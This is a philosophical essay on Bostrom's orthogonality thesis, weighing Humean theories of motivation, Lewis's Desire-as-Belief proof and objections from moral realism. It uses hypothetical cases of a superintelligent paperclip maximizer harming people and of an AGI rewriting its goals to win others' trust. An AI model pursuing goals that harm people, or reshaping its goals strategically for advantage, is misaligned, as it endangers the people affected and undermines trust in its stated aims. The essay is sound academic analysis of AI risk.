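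Other readers take the thesis to mean that an agent will keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom did argue for something like this in 2003, because an agent whose top goal changes will stop pursuing its current one. He compares an agent that guards its goal to a true friend, who wants to go on caring about you. He restricts the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, which he says humans may not have. It also covers only deliberate changes, so a goal could still change by accident.

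In the 2012 paper, Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and treats it as part of instrumental convergence, not orthogonality. He also lists exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of others, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. It might want to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of a long list of goals because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

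Every combination in the table could be possible without goals being stable, and vice versa. Perhaps an agent could start with any combination, but every agent that became very intelligent would drift toward the same goals. Or perhaps agents always keep their goals, but only a few goals are possible in the first place.

### Does the thesis hold in every environment?

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström also found "freely vary" ambiguous. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine whose abilities are not limited to one kind of task.) On their strong version of the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *any* environment. On their weak version, each such pair is compatible in *some* environment. The difference is like that between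 saying that nearly all plants will grow in any soil and saying that nearly every plant has some soil in which it will grow.

They offer counterexamples to the strong version. In one, Alice can play either Nice or Mean, and a machine promises to reward her if she plays Nice. The machine would rather reward her for playing Nice than have her play Mean, but once she has played Nice, it does even better by keeping the reward. Alice expects this, so she plays Mean.

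An example with invented figures shows how the machine can escape this problem. Suppose that it wants only paperclips, that Alice's playing Nice would let it make 10 more of them, and that rewarding her would mean making 3 fewer. If Alice trusted it, it would gain 7 paperclips by rewarding her or 10 by cheating her. Because she expects it to cheat, she won't play Nice, and it gains nothing.

The machine therefore rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5 paperclips, and it lets Alice see the change. Cheating her would now score only 5, while paying her would score 7, so Alice plays Nice and the machine pays her. It ends up with 7 more paperclips than it would otherwise have had, so changing its goal was the right choice even by the standard of its old goal.

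For this to work, the machine must care how others treat it, and those others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The machine must also be intelligent enough to think of the plan, so its goals end up depending on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues therefore count the case against orthogonality.

They expect the size of the effect to depend on the competition. A machine far more powerful than everything around it doesn't need to win anyone's trust, and they accept that the full thesis applies to it. A machine that faces a few powerful rivals will probably change its goals somewhat. If many equally powerful machines are struggling to survive, each may have to give up almost all of its original goal, and all of the machines may end up with nearly the same one.

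Miller and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments do not count against the weak version, which is enough for Bostrom's existence claim. The arguments may not refute the strong version either. Just before it rewrites itself, the machine is highly intelligent, wants only paperclips and is already dealing with Alice. So the combination is possible in that environment but does not last, as with the mind that wants to be stupid. Miller and colleagues accept that one could treat most of their cases as exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals. That seems the better description, and Bostrom had already allowed for such exceptions when he said that agents might change their goals to win trust.

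Arbital also distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one, but its distinction is different and does not involve the environment. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way. The strong form would be false if, for instance, a machine could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it less intelligent.

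### The 2014 wording

Bostrom restated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The new version begins "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal" and then repeats the second sentence of the 2012 version unchanged. The words "axes", "possible agents" and "freely vary" no longer appear in the thesis itself. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), another blog post, quotes the new version in full, and *Superintelligence 9*, part of a reading guide to the book, opens its summary with the same words.

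Some of them remain in the book. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* quotes the surrounding passage beside the 2012 text. Just before stating the thesis, Bostrom still describes a graph with two axes, on which each point represents a "logically possible artificial agent". He no longer calls the constraints weak, but says that one could add "some qualifications" to the picture. He warns readers not to let these obscure "the basic point about the independence of intelligence and motivation".

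The thesis is therefore still about possible agents, but someone who sees only the sentence that people usually quote has just the words "could in principle" to show it. Dropping "freely vary" was an improvement, since it removed the suggestion of movement. Calling the basic point "independence" was less helpful, because it invites the statistical reading. (The word was not new, as Bostrom had also used it in the 2012 paper, though not in introducing the thesis.)

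### Earlier statements of the idea

Most of the idea predates the name "orthogonality thesis". In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a sole goal that was "completely arbitrary", and gave the paperclip example. He cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which had already discussed how AI psychology was likely to differ from human psychology.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, came closer to the general form of the thesis. He claimed that the space of possible minds contains "at least one mind with almost any kind of logically consistent property". About two to the trillionth power minds can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that *every* such mind does something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* does it has that many chances to be true.

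This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about all minds, but it can't show that any particular combination is possible. There are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, but none is prime. Similarly, if a Kantian has a sound argument that no fully rational mind could want only paperclips, then the space of possible minds contains no such mind, however large the space is. Arbital concedes that the argument from the size of this space is very generic, since it would apply to any other property of a mind.

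In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which intelligence might make a machine treat people well. Doing so might benefit the machine, the machine might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these is reliable unless people design for it. In a talk, Fox argued that being good benefits an agent only while others can monitor, reward and punish it, and that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. He also pointed out that humans can survive in only a narrow range of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals would probably be bad for us.

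In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) agreed with Fox that people should not count on benevolence, but doubted some of the arguments. Cannon questioned whether a machine that set out to make money and wrecked everything that makes money possible would really be superintelligent. Perhaps it would not be, but a better planner with the same goal would keep the economy going for as long as it needed one, without having to care about the people in it.

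Fox and Shulman's conclusion, that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, is weaker than Bostrom's. It requires only that one superintelligence without benevolence be possible. Bostrom claims that a superintelligence could have nearly any final goal, which could be false even if some superintelligences would be cruel or indifferent.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) listed Bostrom's 2003 paper, a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, Fox and Shulman's paper and Chalmers's paper as works warning that an unstoppable AI whose goals differed from ours could be disastrous. So at least some people in the field saw these papers as part of one discussion. Bostrom's 2012 paper does not show whether he drew on Chalmers's remarks about Hume and Kant. He cites Chalmers's paper only in note 6, on instrumental drives, and not in the section on orthogonality. This omission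 proves little, since he also leaves out Fox and Shulman's paper and his own paperclip paper. But he had published the main idea seven years before Chalmers's paper, so he did not need to get it from there.

Hume appears in Bostrom's section on orthogonality as the source of the Humean theory of motivation, the one Humean claim that Chalmers had left out.

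## How much support Hume's theory of motivation gives the thesis

Bostrom uses Hume's theory to answer a possible objection: that any sufficiently intelligent mind would acquire certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily produce certain motivations. If so, great intelligence would rule out many final goals. Bostrom replies that, according to Hume, "belief and motive are separate", so a belief about what is good doesn't motivate anyone who lacks a relevant desire.

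Suppose a paperclip maximizer reads everything ever written about ethics and correctly concludes that melting down a hospital's beds for wire would be wrong. If Hume's theory is true, this discovery alone won't stop it. The machine can use the discovery to predict that people will object, much as it would use a fact about the melting point of steel. It will spare the beds for moral reasons only if it also wants to avoid doing wrong.

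Hume's theory supports the thesis only by removing one objection to it. To show that such a machine is possible, Bostrom relies on his point that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He says that the thesis "can draw support from" the theory but does not presuppose it, because the thesis might be true even if moral beliefs can motivate. In a footnote he cites three defences of the theory, from 1987, 1988 and 2009, without describing their arguments. They defend rather different claims, and it matters which of these he needs.

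### Why a goal has to be a desire

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued from "direction of fit". If you believe there is milk in the fridge and find none, the belief is wrong and you should drop it. But if you want there to be milk and find none, the desire isn't mistaken, and what should change is the contents of the fridge. Smith explained this difference by how the two states behave. When someone sees the empty shelf, the belief tends to disappear, whereas the desire tends to persist and lead them to buy some milk.

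The argument then has four steps:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. A state that the world has to fit is a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The desire need not be a feeling, or even something the person knows about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* repeats Smith's example of a vain man who chooses a shop because it has a mirror, without realizing this is why.

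Nothing in these steps is specific to human beings, so if they are sound, they also apply to machines with goals. The weak point is step 3, because a single state might have both directions of fit. Philosophers call such a state a "besire". The accountant's friend thinks that the thought "I owe him an apology" could move the accountant by itself. That thought has to fit the facts about who has wronged whom, but it might also dispose the accountant to go next door and apologize, and so make the world fit. The two are compatible because the thought would have to fit one fact and would help to bring about another.

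Humeans can reply that a person can have the belief without the motive. A depressed man may still believe that he owes an apology after losing all inclination to make one. This is good evidence that the belief and the motive are separate states in people, but much weaker evidence about other possible minds.

A Humean could instead define a desire as any state that sets a goal, which would include besires. The theory would then be true of every agent, but it would no longer support Bostrom's thesis. If the machine's conclusion about the hospital beds could itself count as a desire, then learning a moral truth could supply a goal. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a quick reply to *The Humean Theory of Motivation* in the same journal, objected that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides and had given no argument that would settle it. Law points out in *The Irrelevance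 of Direction of Fit* that Smith himself calls the Humean view a "dogma".

### Could a desire just be a belief?

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis argued against an opponent who says that some desires are beliefs about what is good. In the opponent's example, your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, an affable and sensible old friend, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good. Lewis answers that you also want to hire the best candidate. He calls this desire "cold" because you take no pleasure in the prospect of satisfying it, but he points out that nobody said only warm desires can move us.

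The opponent can accept the cold desire and say that it is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis calls the general claim "Desire as Belief". He tries to show that it conflicts with decision theory, the standard mathematical account of how a rational agent's beliefs and desires are related.

Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. C(A) is your credence in A, meaning how confident you are of it on a scale from 0 to 1, and V(A) is how much you want it, on the same scale. Desire as Belief says that in any rational state of mind

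V(A) = C(Å).

Lewis's 1988 proof that this fails is long, and he later called it needlessly complicated. He gave a shorter one in a sequel, *Desire as Belief II* (1996). As J. Robert G. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets it out, the proof begins with the rule for calculating how much an agent wants something:

V(A) = Σ C(*w* | A) *u*(*w*).

Here each *w* is a complete way things might be, *u*(*w*) is how much you value it, and C(*w* | A) is your credence in it given that A is true. V(A) is therefore an average over the ways A might come true.

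Now suppose that you learn that A is true. This rules out only the possibilities in which A is false, and these never entered the average, so V(A) stays the same. Your credence in Å, however, becomes C(Å | A). If Desire as Belief holds both before and after you learn A, then V(A) equals C(Å) before and C(Å | A) afterwards. Since V(A) has not changed, it follows that

C(Å | A) = C(Å).

You must think that whether Meane gets the job doesn't affect whether it would be good for Meane to get it.

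Even if your credences meet this condition now, they can stop meeting it when you learn something new. Suppose that C(A) is 0.5, C(Å) is 0.4, and A and Å are independent. A colleague who knows both the result and the merits, and whom you trust completely, tells you only that "A or Å" is true, meaning that Meane got the job, or it would be good for Meane to get it, or both. You then rule out the case in which neither is true and scale up your credences in the other three cases so that they add up to 1.

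| | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not be good | 0.3 | 0 |

Your credence that it would be good for Meane to get the job has risen from 0.4 to 4/7, or about 0.57. But C(Å | A) is 2/7 divided by 5/7, which is still 0.4, so the two credences are no longer equal. V(A) is also still 0.4, because the message ruled out only a case in which Meane doesn't get the job. You are now more confident that the appointment would be good, but you don't want it any more than before. Desire as Belief implies that this can't happen to a rational person, even though you only followed the ordinary rules for revising your beliefs.

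Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the proof fails whether the agent takes plain facts and facts about value to be independent or correlated. For the independent case, they construct a model in which Desire as Belief holds for plain facts, and continues to hold as long as the agent learns only plain facts. The colleague's message is not a plain fact, since it mixes the result with its merits. If A and Å are instead correlated, Bradley and List see no reason why learning A must leave your desire for A unchanged. For example, you may think so highly of the hiring committee that its choice of Meane would be evidence that Meane was a good choice. If the news makes you think better of the appointment, perhaps you should also want it more.

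The second half of this reply is appealing, but it requires Bradley and List to let the values *u*(*w*) change with the evidence. If those values stay fixed, the rule for V(A) implies that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Lewis had argued that the values *u*(*w*) can't change, because a complete way that things might be already includes the truth about what is good. The first half works only if agents never learn mixed facts. Williams also thinks that a defender of the thesis might deny that every proposition is something one could coherently learn on its own, but it is hard to see what would stop anyone from receiving the colleague's message.

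The anti-Humean can avoid the problem more easily by changing the thesis slightly. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) proposed that a rational person wants things to the extent of their *expected goodness*, and argued that this is consistent with decision theory. If things are either good or not, the proposal becomes V(A) = C(Å | A). In the example, both sides of this equation are 0.4 before and after the message. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) reports that Lewis himself split Desire as Belief into this equation and the independence condition, and blamed the trouble on the independence condition. It adds that Desire as Belief is only one of several anti-Humean positions, and Lewis had said that he was answering only "one sort of opponent".

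Lewis's proof suits Bostrom's purpose in one respect, because it covers any agent that obeys decision theory, not just human beings. But it doesn't rule out a machine that always wants things exactly as much as it expects them to be good. If every superintelligence had to be like that, the orthogonality thesis would be false, even though Lewis's proof would still be correct.

### Can reasoning produce a new desire?

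Hume said that reason is the slave of the passions. This would be an odd thing to say if reasoning could create passions out of beliefs alone. Neil Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, therefore states the Humean theory as two principles:

- **The Desire-Belief Theory of Action:** desire is necessary for action, and no other mental state is necessary except a belief about how to get what one desires.
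- **Desire Out? Desire In!:** reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among the premises of the reasoning.

Under the second principle, reasoning can turn a desire for tea into a desire to fill the kettle, but reasoning from beliefs alone cannot create a basic desire, one that serves no further desire. This would protect the paperclip maximizer's goal from its reading in ethics, because reasoning from what it read could lead it to new ways of getting what it already wanted, but not to wanting something new for its own sake.

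The principle looks least plausible when someone seems to acquire a concern just by learning something. The philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a student, Roberta, who grew up in comfort, only vaguely aware that poverty exists. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung and low wages and whose employers break the law to keep unions out. The film shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks her vivid awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, without the help of any earlier desire.

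Sinhababu replies that her shock is evidence of an earlier desire. People feel dismay when they discover that something they care about is going worse than they thought. Roberta already wanted others not to suffer, but nothing in her sheltered life had brought this desire to mind. He says he likewise strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but most days he doesn't think about it because she is safe. He also imagines Pinkerton, who watches the same film and pictures the workers' situation just as vividly, but despises them and asks about summer work as one of the employers' thugs.

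Darwall could answer that Pinkerton fails to see that the suffering is a reason to help. But Sinhababu's main argument is an appeal to simplicity and does not depend on Pinkerton. Both sides need desires to explain hunger, thirst and lust. If desires can also explain Roberta, we do not need a second process in which beliefs create motives by themselves.

Sinhababu treats the sense of duty in the same way. A teacher who has promised to mark essays, and stays in to do it instead of going to a party, may say "I have to, but I don't want to". On his account, the teacher is moved by an aversion to breaking the promise, which is why the thought of breaking it brings anxiety rather than disappointment. Someone surrounded by bees feels the same kind of anxiety, which nobody explains by a moral belief. This gives some independent evidence for the cold desires that Lewis had only pointed to.

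This is persuasive as an account of people. But simplicity can show only that we don't need to suppose human beings have a second process, not that no mind could have one. Sinhababu defends the theory as a truth about human psychology, and says he does not think it is a *necessary* truth. His argument doesn't rule out building a machine that goes directly from the belief "this is wrong" to an aversion to doing it.

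It would be enough for Bostrom's thesis if some possible minds at each level of intelligence were Humean. If Sinhababu is right, human beings are examples up to the human level. But evidence about how people feel when they break promises does not show whether a superintelligent mind could also be Humean.

### Why the theory does not entail the thesis

Even if the Humean theory of motivation is true of every possible agent, it doesn't follow that agents of any intelligence could have any final goal. It could be that every agent needs a desire in order to act, but that very intelligent agents can have only certain desires. The accountant's wife, who expects intelligence to cure her husband's grudge, can therefore accept the Humean theory.

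Michael Smith himself later combined the theory with a claim of this kind. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he accepted that every action needs both a desire and a belief about means, and he also held that fully rational agents would converge in what they desire. Smith (2024) reviews the reasoning in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. We can criticize even a desire for something wanted for its own sake if it is not general enough or does not cohere with the person's other desires. But people with perfectly coherent desires might still want very different things. Smith thought this would make what is desirable arbitrary, so he added the condition that something is desirable only if every possible being whose desires had survived all such criticism would want it.

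He also explained how agents might come to agree. Someone who believes that a thing is desirable and does not want it is to that extent incoherent. As argument improves people's beliefs about what is desirable, coherence requires their desires to change to match. If the paperclip maximizer reasoned this way, it would conclude that it is desirable for patients to have beds, and then come to want them to have beds. This new desire, together with its beliefs about where wire comes from, would keep it out of the hospital. It would never act without a desire, so its behavior would fit the Humean theory of motivation.

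On Hume's theory, a belief cannot motivate action without a desire, but this does not rule out a belief causing a desire. Bostrom therefore goes further than the theory he has just stated when he sums up Hume's position as "belief and motive are separate", and only this stronger claim answers the objection.

Thomas Nagel had used the same gap in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by reasoning. Someone who has just had a large lunch may go out and buy food for tomorrow. This person wants to have food tomorrow, but on Nagel's view they want it because they see that tomorrow's hunger is a reason to act today. The desire accompanies the action but is not the source of the motive. Sinhababu counts Nagel, Darwall and John McDowell among the philosophers who reject Desire Out?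 Desire In! but accept the Desire-Belief Theory of Action.

Smith now thinks his 1994 argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each consider the other's arguments carefully. One ends up with utilitarian desires, and the other with desires based on a theory of what people owe one another. We would already need to know what is desirable to say which of them had reasoned ideally, but the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable.

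Smith has replaced the argument with one for a more limited convergence. Ideal agents, he now says, reliably do what they have most reason to do. Conflicts with other people, or with their own later desires, could prevent this. So all possible ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities needed to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and want not to interfere when others use those abilities. They may otherwise want anything. Smith considers an agent strong enough to dominate everyone else, and objects that its success would be fragile, since it might have been weaker. That objection seems fair against a human tyrant, but it has less force against a superintelligence with a very large lead over everyone else.

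Although Smith's 1994 argument fails, the orthogonality thesis still does not follow from Hume's theory. Smith's earlier position only has to be consistent to show this, even if it is false. It contradicts the orthogonality thesis only if we add the premise that enough intelligence brings full rationality, because Smith was writing about *fully rational* agents and Bostrom writes about intelligent ones. Someone who accepted that premise could also accept the Humean theory of motivation, agree with Smith's 1994 position, and reject Bostrom's thesis without contradiction.

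Desire Out? Desire In! is the stronger Humean claim that would exclude this. If it held for all possible agents, no agent could reason from beliefs about what is desirable to a new basic desire, so neither Nagel's account nor Smith's could be right. Sinhababu points out that *The Moral Problem* contains no such principle and that Smith's solution would fail if it were added.

Even this principle does not entail orthogonality, because it restricts only *reasoning*. People's desires also change as they grow up, fall ill or get used to things. If becoming more intelligent changes what a mind wants in some such way, the accountant's wife is right, even though no one has reasoned their way to a desire. The principle also leaves open which desires a mind can have in the first place. To close these gaps, a Humean would have to add that a mind of any intelligence could start with any basic desire,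 and that being intelligent would not take the desire away. The first claim is more or less the orthogonality thesis, so a Humean who relied on it would be assuming what the theory was meant to support.

Later writers have not always distinguished the two. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) states Bostrom's thesis and then adds that, "relatedly", Hume argued that a passion can never be rationally derived. "In other words", it says, an AGI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not conclude that they are pointless. This Humean claim is close to Desire Out? Desire In!, and is not the theory that Bostrom cites. The survey also moves from what an AGI could be like to what it will do. Someone who first met the thesis there could easily think that it depends on Hume's view of reason, though Bostrom was careful to deny this.

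## If moral beliefs can motivate: the main objection and the replies

Suppose Hume was wrong, and some beliefs move people to act without a separate desire. If the belief that an act is wrong is one of them, then a machine intelligent enough to find out which acts are wrong might not be able to have just any goal. Bostrom accepts that very low intelligence rules out some goals, because complicated goals take up memory. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, John Danaher (2012) set out an argument that high intelligence rules out others.

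### The motivating-belief objection

Slightly shortened, Danaher's argument is:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to act in line with accurate moral beliefs.
4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals, allow others and require yet others.
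5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that it can't have certain final goals.

Danaher thinks premise 1 is close to being true by definition, since an agent can't plan well without accurate beliefs about the world. People sometimes appeal to history to support the premise for moral beliefs in particular. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence. Einstein and many of the other physicists who left Germany were Jewish, and hardly needed great intelligence to recognize that the Nazis were evil. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had each won a Nobel Prize in physics, supported Hitler.

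Danaher admits that premise 4 might be false, because the accurate view could be that everything is permitted. He also considers nihilism, roughly the view that nothing really matters. If nihilism is true, a very intelligent agent might see every goal as open to question and be able to adopt any of them, though Danaher thinks it could no longer have an *ultimate* goal. That last step seems too quick, because a woman who decides that nothing matters in the grand scheme of things can still love her children for their own sake.

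Danaher calls premise 2 the obvious flaw, because Hume's followers reject it. But even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't contradict Bostrom, because it is about what is likely and the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Danaher's later version, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, assumes that the number of true beliefs goes up with intelligence, and concludes that a superintelligence *must* have certain goals and *cannot* have others. This contradicts Bostrom, but it doesn't follow. An agent could go on acquiring true beliefs forever without acquiring any moral ones, just as a library could buy a book every day forever without buying a cookbook. The objection works only if there is some level of intelligence above which every agent has the moral beliefs in question.

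An agent can also act on a moral belief without losing the goal it conflicts with. Suppose the paperclip maximizer concludes that it would be wrong to melt down the hospital beds, and this belief moves it to leave them alone. It may still want the wire, as a dieter who turns down cake may still want the cake. The objection most directly rules out a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, because if the objection is right, every superintelligence would also have at least some moral motive. The effect on its behavior would depend on how strong that motive is.

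### What would have to be true

Olle Häggström raised moral realism as a possible weakness of Bostrom's view in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). In a later paper, Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, listed what has to be true for intelligence to force a machine to be moral:

- There are objective moral truths.
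- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". (His name for the claim that agents can learn moral truths is "moral cognitivism", but philosophers usually use that term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.)

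Häggström discusses Müller and Cannon's example of a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at Go. The example shows why all of this is needed. Part of being intelligent is rejecting false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. But if there is no objective truth that killing is wrong, the machine has nothing to discover, however intelligent it becomes. If we defined "killing is wrong" to mean, for example, that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, there would be something to discover, and the machine could easily work out that it is true. But the machine cares about Go, not the Ten Commandments, so Häggström expects its reaction to be "Yes, but so what". Only the claim that moral knowledge compels action rules this reaction out.

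That claim is much stronger than ordinary motivational internalism, which guarantees only what *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls a "minimal motivation". A stronger motivation can override a minimal one, but Häggström needs the moral motivation to override those that conflict with it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) seems to overlook this difference. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also says that moral agents can break moral laws, and that this is why we can praise and blame them. If so, an AI could be a genuine moral agent, know what is right and do something else.

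Philosophers disagree about most of these questions. Dung quotes the 2020 PhilPapers survey results for metaethicists, who specialize in the nature of morality. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the figures for all respondents. Each figure is the share who accept or lean toward a view. Externalism is the view that moral judgement has no necessary link with motivation.

| | Metaethicists | All respondents |
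|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Internalism | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Externalism | 44.80% | 39.33% |

Dung calls the argument's premises "reasonably popular", which is true of each one separately, but the argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. If the same people answered both questions, it could be as low as 6.5%. The survey did not ask whether moral truths can be known, or about Häggström's stronger form of internalism. Internalism also seems to be becoming less popular. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation* includes a comparison with the 2009 survey, in which internalism fell from about 35% to 30% and externalism rose from about 30% to 33%.

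Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not save us. Häggström considers the case where the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", Bostrom's word for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Human brains are presumably not that arrangement, so we would all die. The same worry came up about Chalmers's supermoral machines.

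Danaher concludes that, since realism and internalism are both uncertain and the stakes are high, we should probably proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true. This seems right. If the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence will end up acting morally whatever goal its designers gave it, so their care in choosing the goal will have been unnecessary but harmless, whereas if it is false, that care was needed. Häggström reasons similarly that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk from superintelligence but does not remove it.

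### Desires strong enough to override

Bostrom anticipated the objection in the 2012 paper, where he gives three ways his thesis could be true even if Hume's theory of motivation is false. One is that an agent of any intelligence might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. The paperclip maximizer would then have some motivation to spare the hospital beds, but would melt them anyway.

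Danaher doubts this. If moral beliefs motivate at all, he would expect them to motivate very strongly, because they characteristically give us decisive reasons. In 2014 he added that a staunch moral realist would say the same. But a decisive reason need not be a strong motive. A father may be certain that he ought to stop drinking, and think that no consideration matters more than what it is doing to his children, and still pour another glass. Ordinary internalism leaves almost entirely open how strongly a moral belief motivates.

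Perhaps the motive gets stronger as understanding improves. Suppose the belief that killing is wrong has a strength of 10 in a fairly intelligent machine, 20 in a highly intelligent one and 40 in a superintelligence. A machine whose desire for paperclips has a strength of 30 would be willing to kill for them until it became superintelligent. If its desire had a strength of 50, it would still be willing to kill after that. As long as moral motives have some limit at each level of intelligence, a strong enough desire can outweigh them, and Bostrom's claim about possible agents still holds. The reply gives less assurance about a machine that keeps getting more intelligent, because its moral motive might eventually outweigh its desire. The reply fails if moral beliefs take priority over every desire, however strong.

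Bostrom also assumes that an agent of any intelligence can have an overriding desire. If a treatment made a heroin addict vastly more intelligent, we couldn't simply assume that her overriding craving would remain. The accountant's wife would expect it to disappear. To answer her, Bostrom would have to show that very strong desires of nearly any kind can go with very high intelligence, which is close to the thesis he is defending. His reply therefore answers the objection about motivating beliefs only for someone who already accepts that such desires are possible in very intelligent agents.

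A reader of Danaher's 2014 post objected on an online forum that this reply is effectively Hume's theory. We can measure a motive's strength only against other motives, so saying that some desires could override motivating beliefs amounts to saying that those beliefs could be weak. If they are weak enough, Hume's theory is false but so close to the truth that the difference doesn't matter.

This is partly right. A machine whose moral beliefs always lose to its desires will behave much as a Humean machine would, but not exactly. Suppose it can get the same amount of wire from the hospital or from a scrapyard next door. A Humean machine that wants only paperclips has no preference between them. A machine with even a weak moral motive goes to the scrapyard, because its desire for paperclips favors neither source. Another difference is that Hume's theory is about every agent, whereas Bostrom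 needs only some agents with overriding desires, so he can allow that beliefs alone move other agents all the time.

### Intelligence without the motivating beliefs

Bostrom next suggests that an agent could have any level of intelligence without acquiring the motivating beliefs. In 2012 Danaher wondered what Bostrom could mean by intelligence if it doesn't bring accurate beliefs. By 2014 he was more sympathetic, and compared the suggestion with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to survive, and some false beliefs might do that too, so Plantinga argues that we have no reason to expect evolution to produce minds that form true beliefs. Similarly, a machine might achieve its goals without having true beliefs.

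Danaher notes that many philosophers reject Plantinga's argument, and that people building an AI would presumably try to give it true beliefs. But Bostrom can rely on a weaker claim than Plantinga's. A machine could have excellent beliefs about metallurgy, logistics and the psychology of hospital managers, and have no opinion, true or false, on what is right. Danaher says that Bostrom's point is only that high intelligence may not *entail* true beliefs in the areas we care about, and that this is harder to refute.

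One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a machine can't get far without learning about morality. If its goal is to turn the world into paperclips, people will try to stop it, and it will have to predict what they will do. What people do depends partly on what they think is right. So the machine must learn about right and wrong, and if moral beliefs motivate, it will then stop pursuing that goal.

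But the machine only has to learn what people *believe* is right. A historian can correctly work out every day on which a medieval village would have refused to eat meat, without believing that eating it on those days is wrong. Some moral realists would reply that people hold many of their moral beliefs *because* those beliefs are true, just as they believe in mountains because there are mountains. If so, a really good explanation of human behavior would have to include moral truths. That would help the objection a good deal, but it depends on a further, disputed claim about where moral beliefs come from. And a machine powerful enough to achieve its goals whatever people do wouldn't need the explanation.

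Later in the same section, Bostrom also concedes that there may be moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. He says his thesis could still be true if an agent can be superb at instrumental reasoning while lacking some faculty that full comprehension requires. For example, a mind that has never felt anything might know exactly which burns damage which nerves, and how loudly people scream, without fully understanding what is bad about being burned. This reply is plausible, but it depends heavily on what counts as "full comprehension". If the only sign that an agent hasn't fully comprehended a moral fact is that the fact doesn't motivate it, no example could show that such facts fail to motivate.

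### Minds without beliefs or desires

Bostrom's third suggestion is that a very intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Such a system would have no beliefs that could motivate it. Bostrom adds that his thesis would then hold if people could build such a system "motivated to pursue any given final goal".

Danaher rightly objects that this addition does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis. If a system has no beliefs, it follows only that beliefs won't interfere with its goal, not that the system could have any goal in the first place. Bostrom has to assume that separately.

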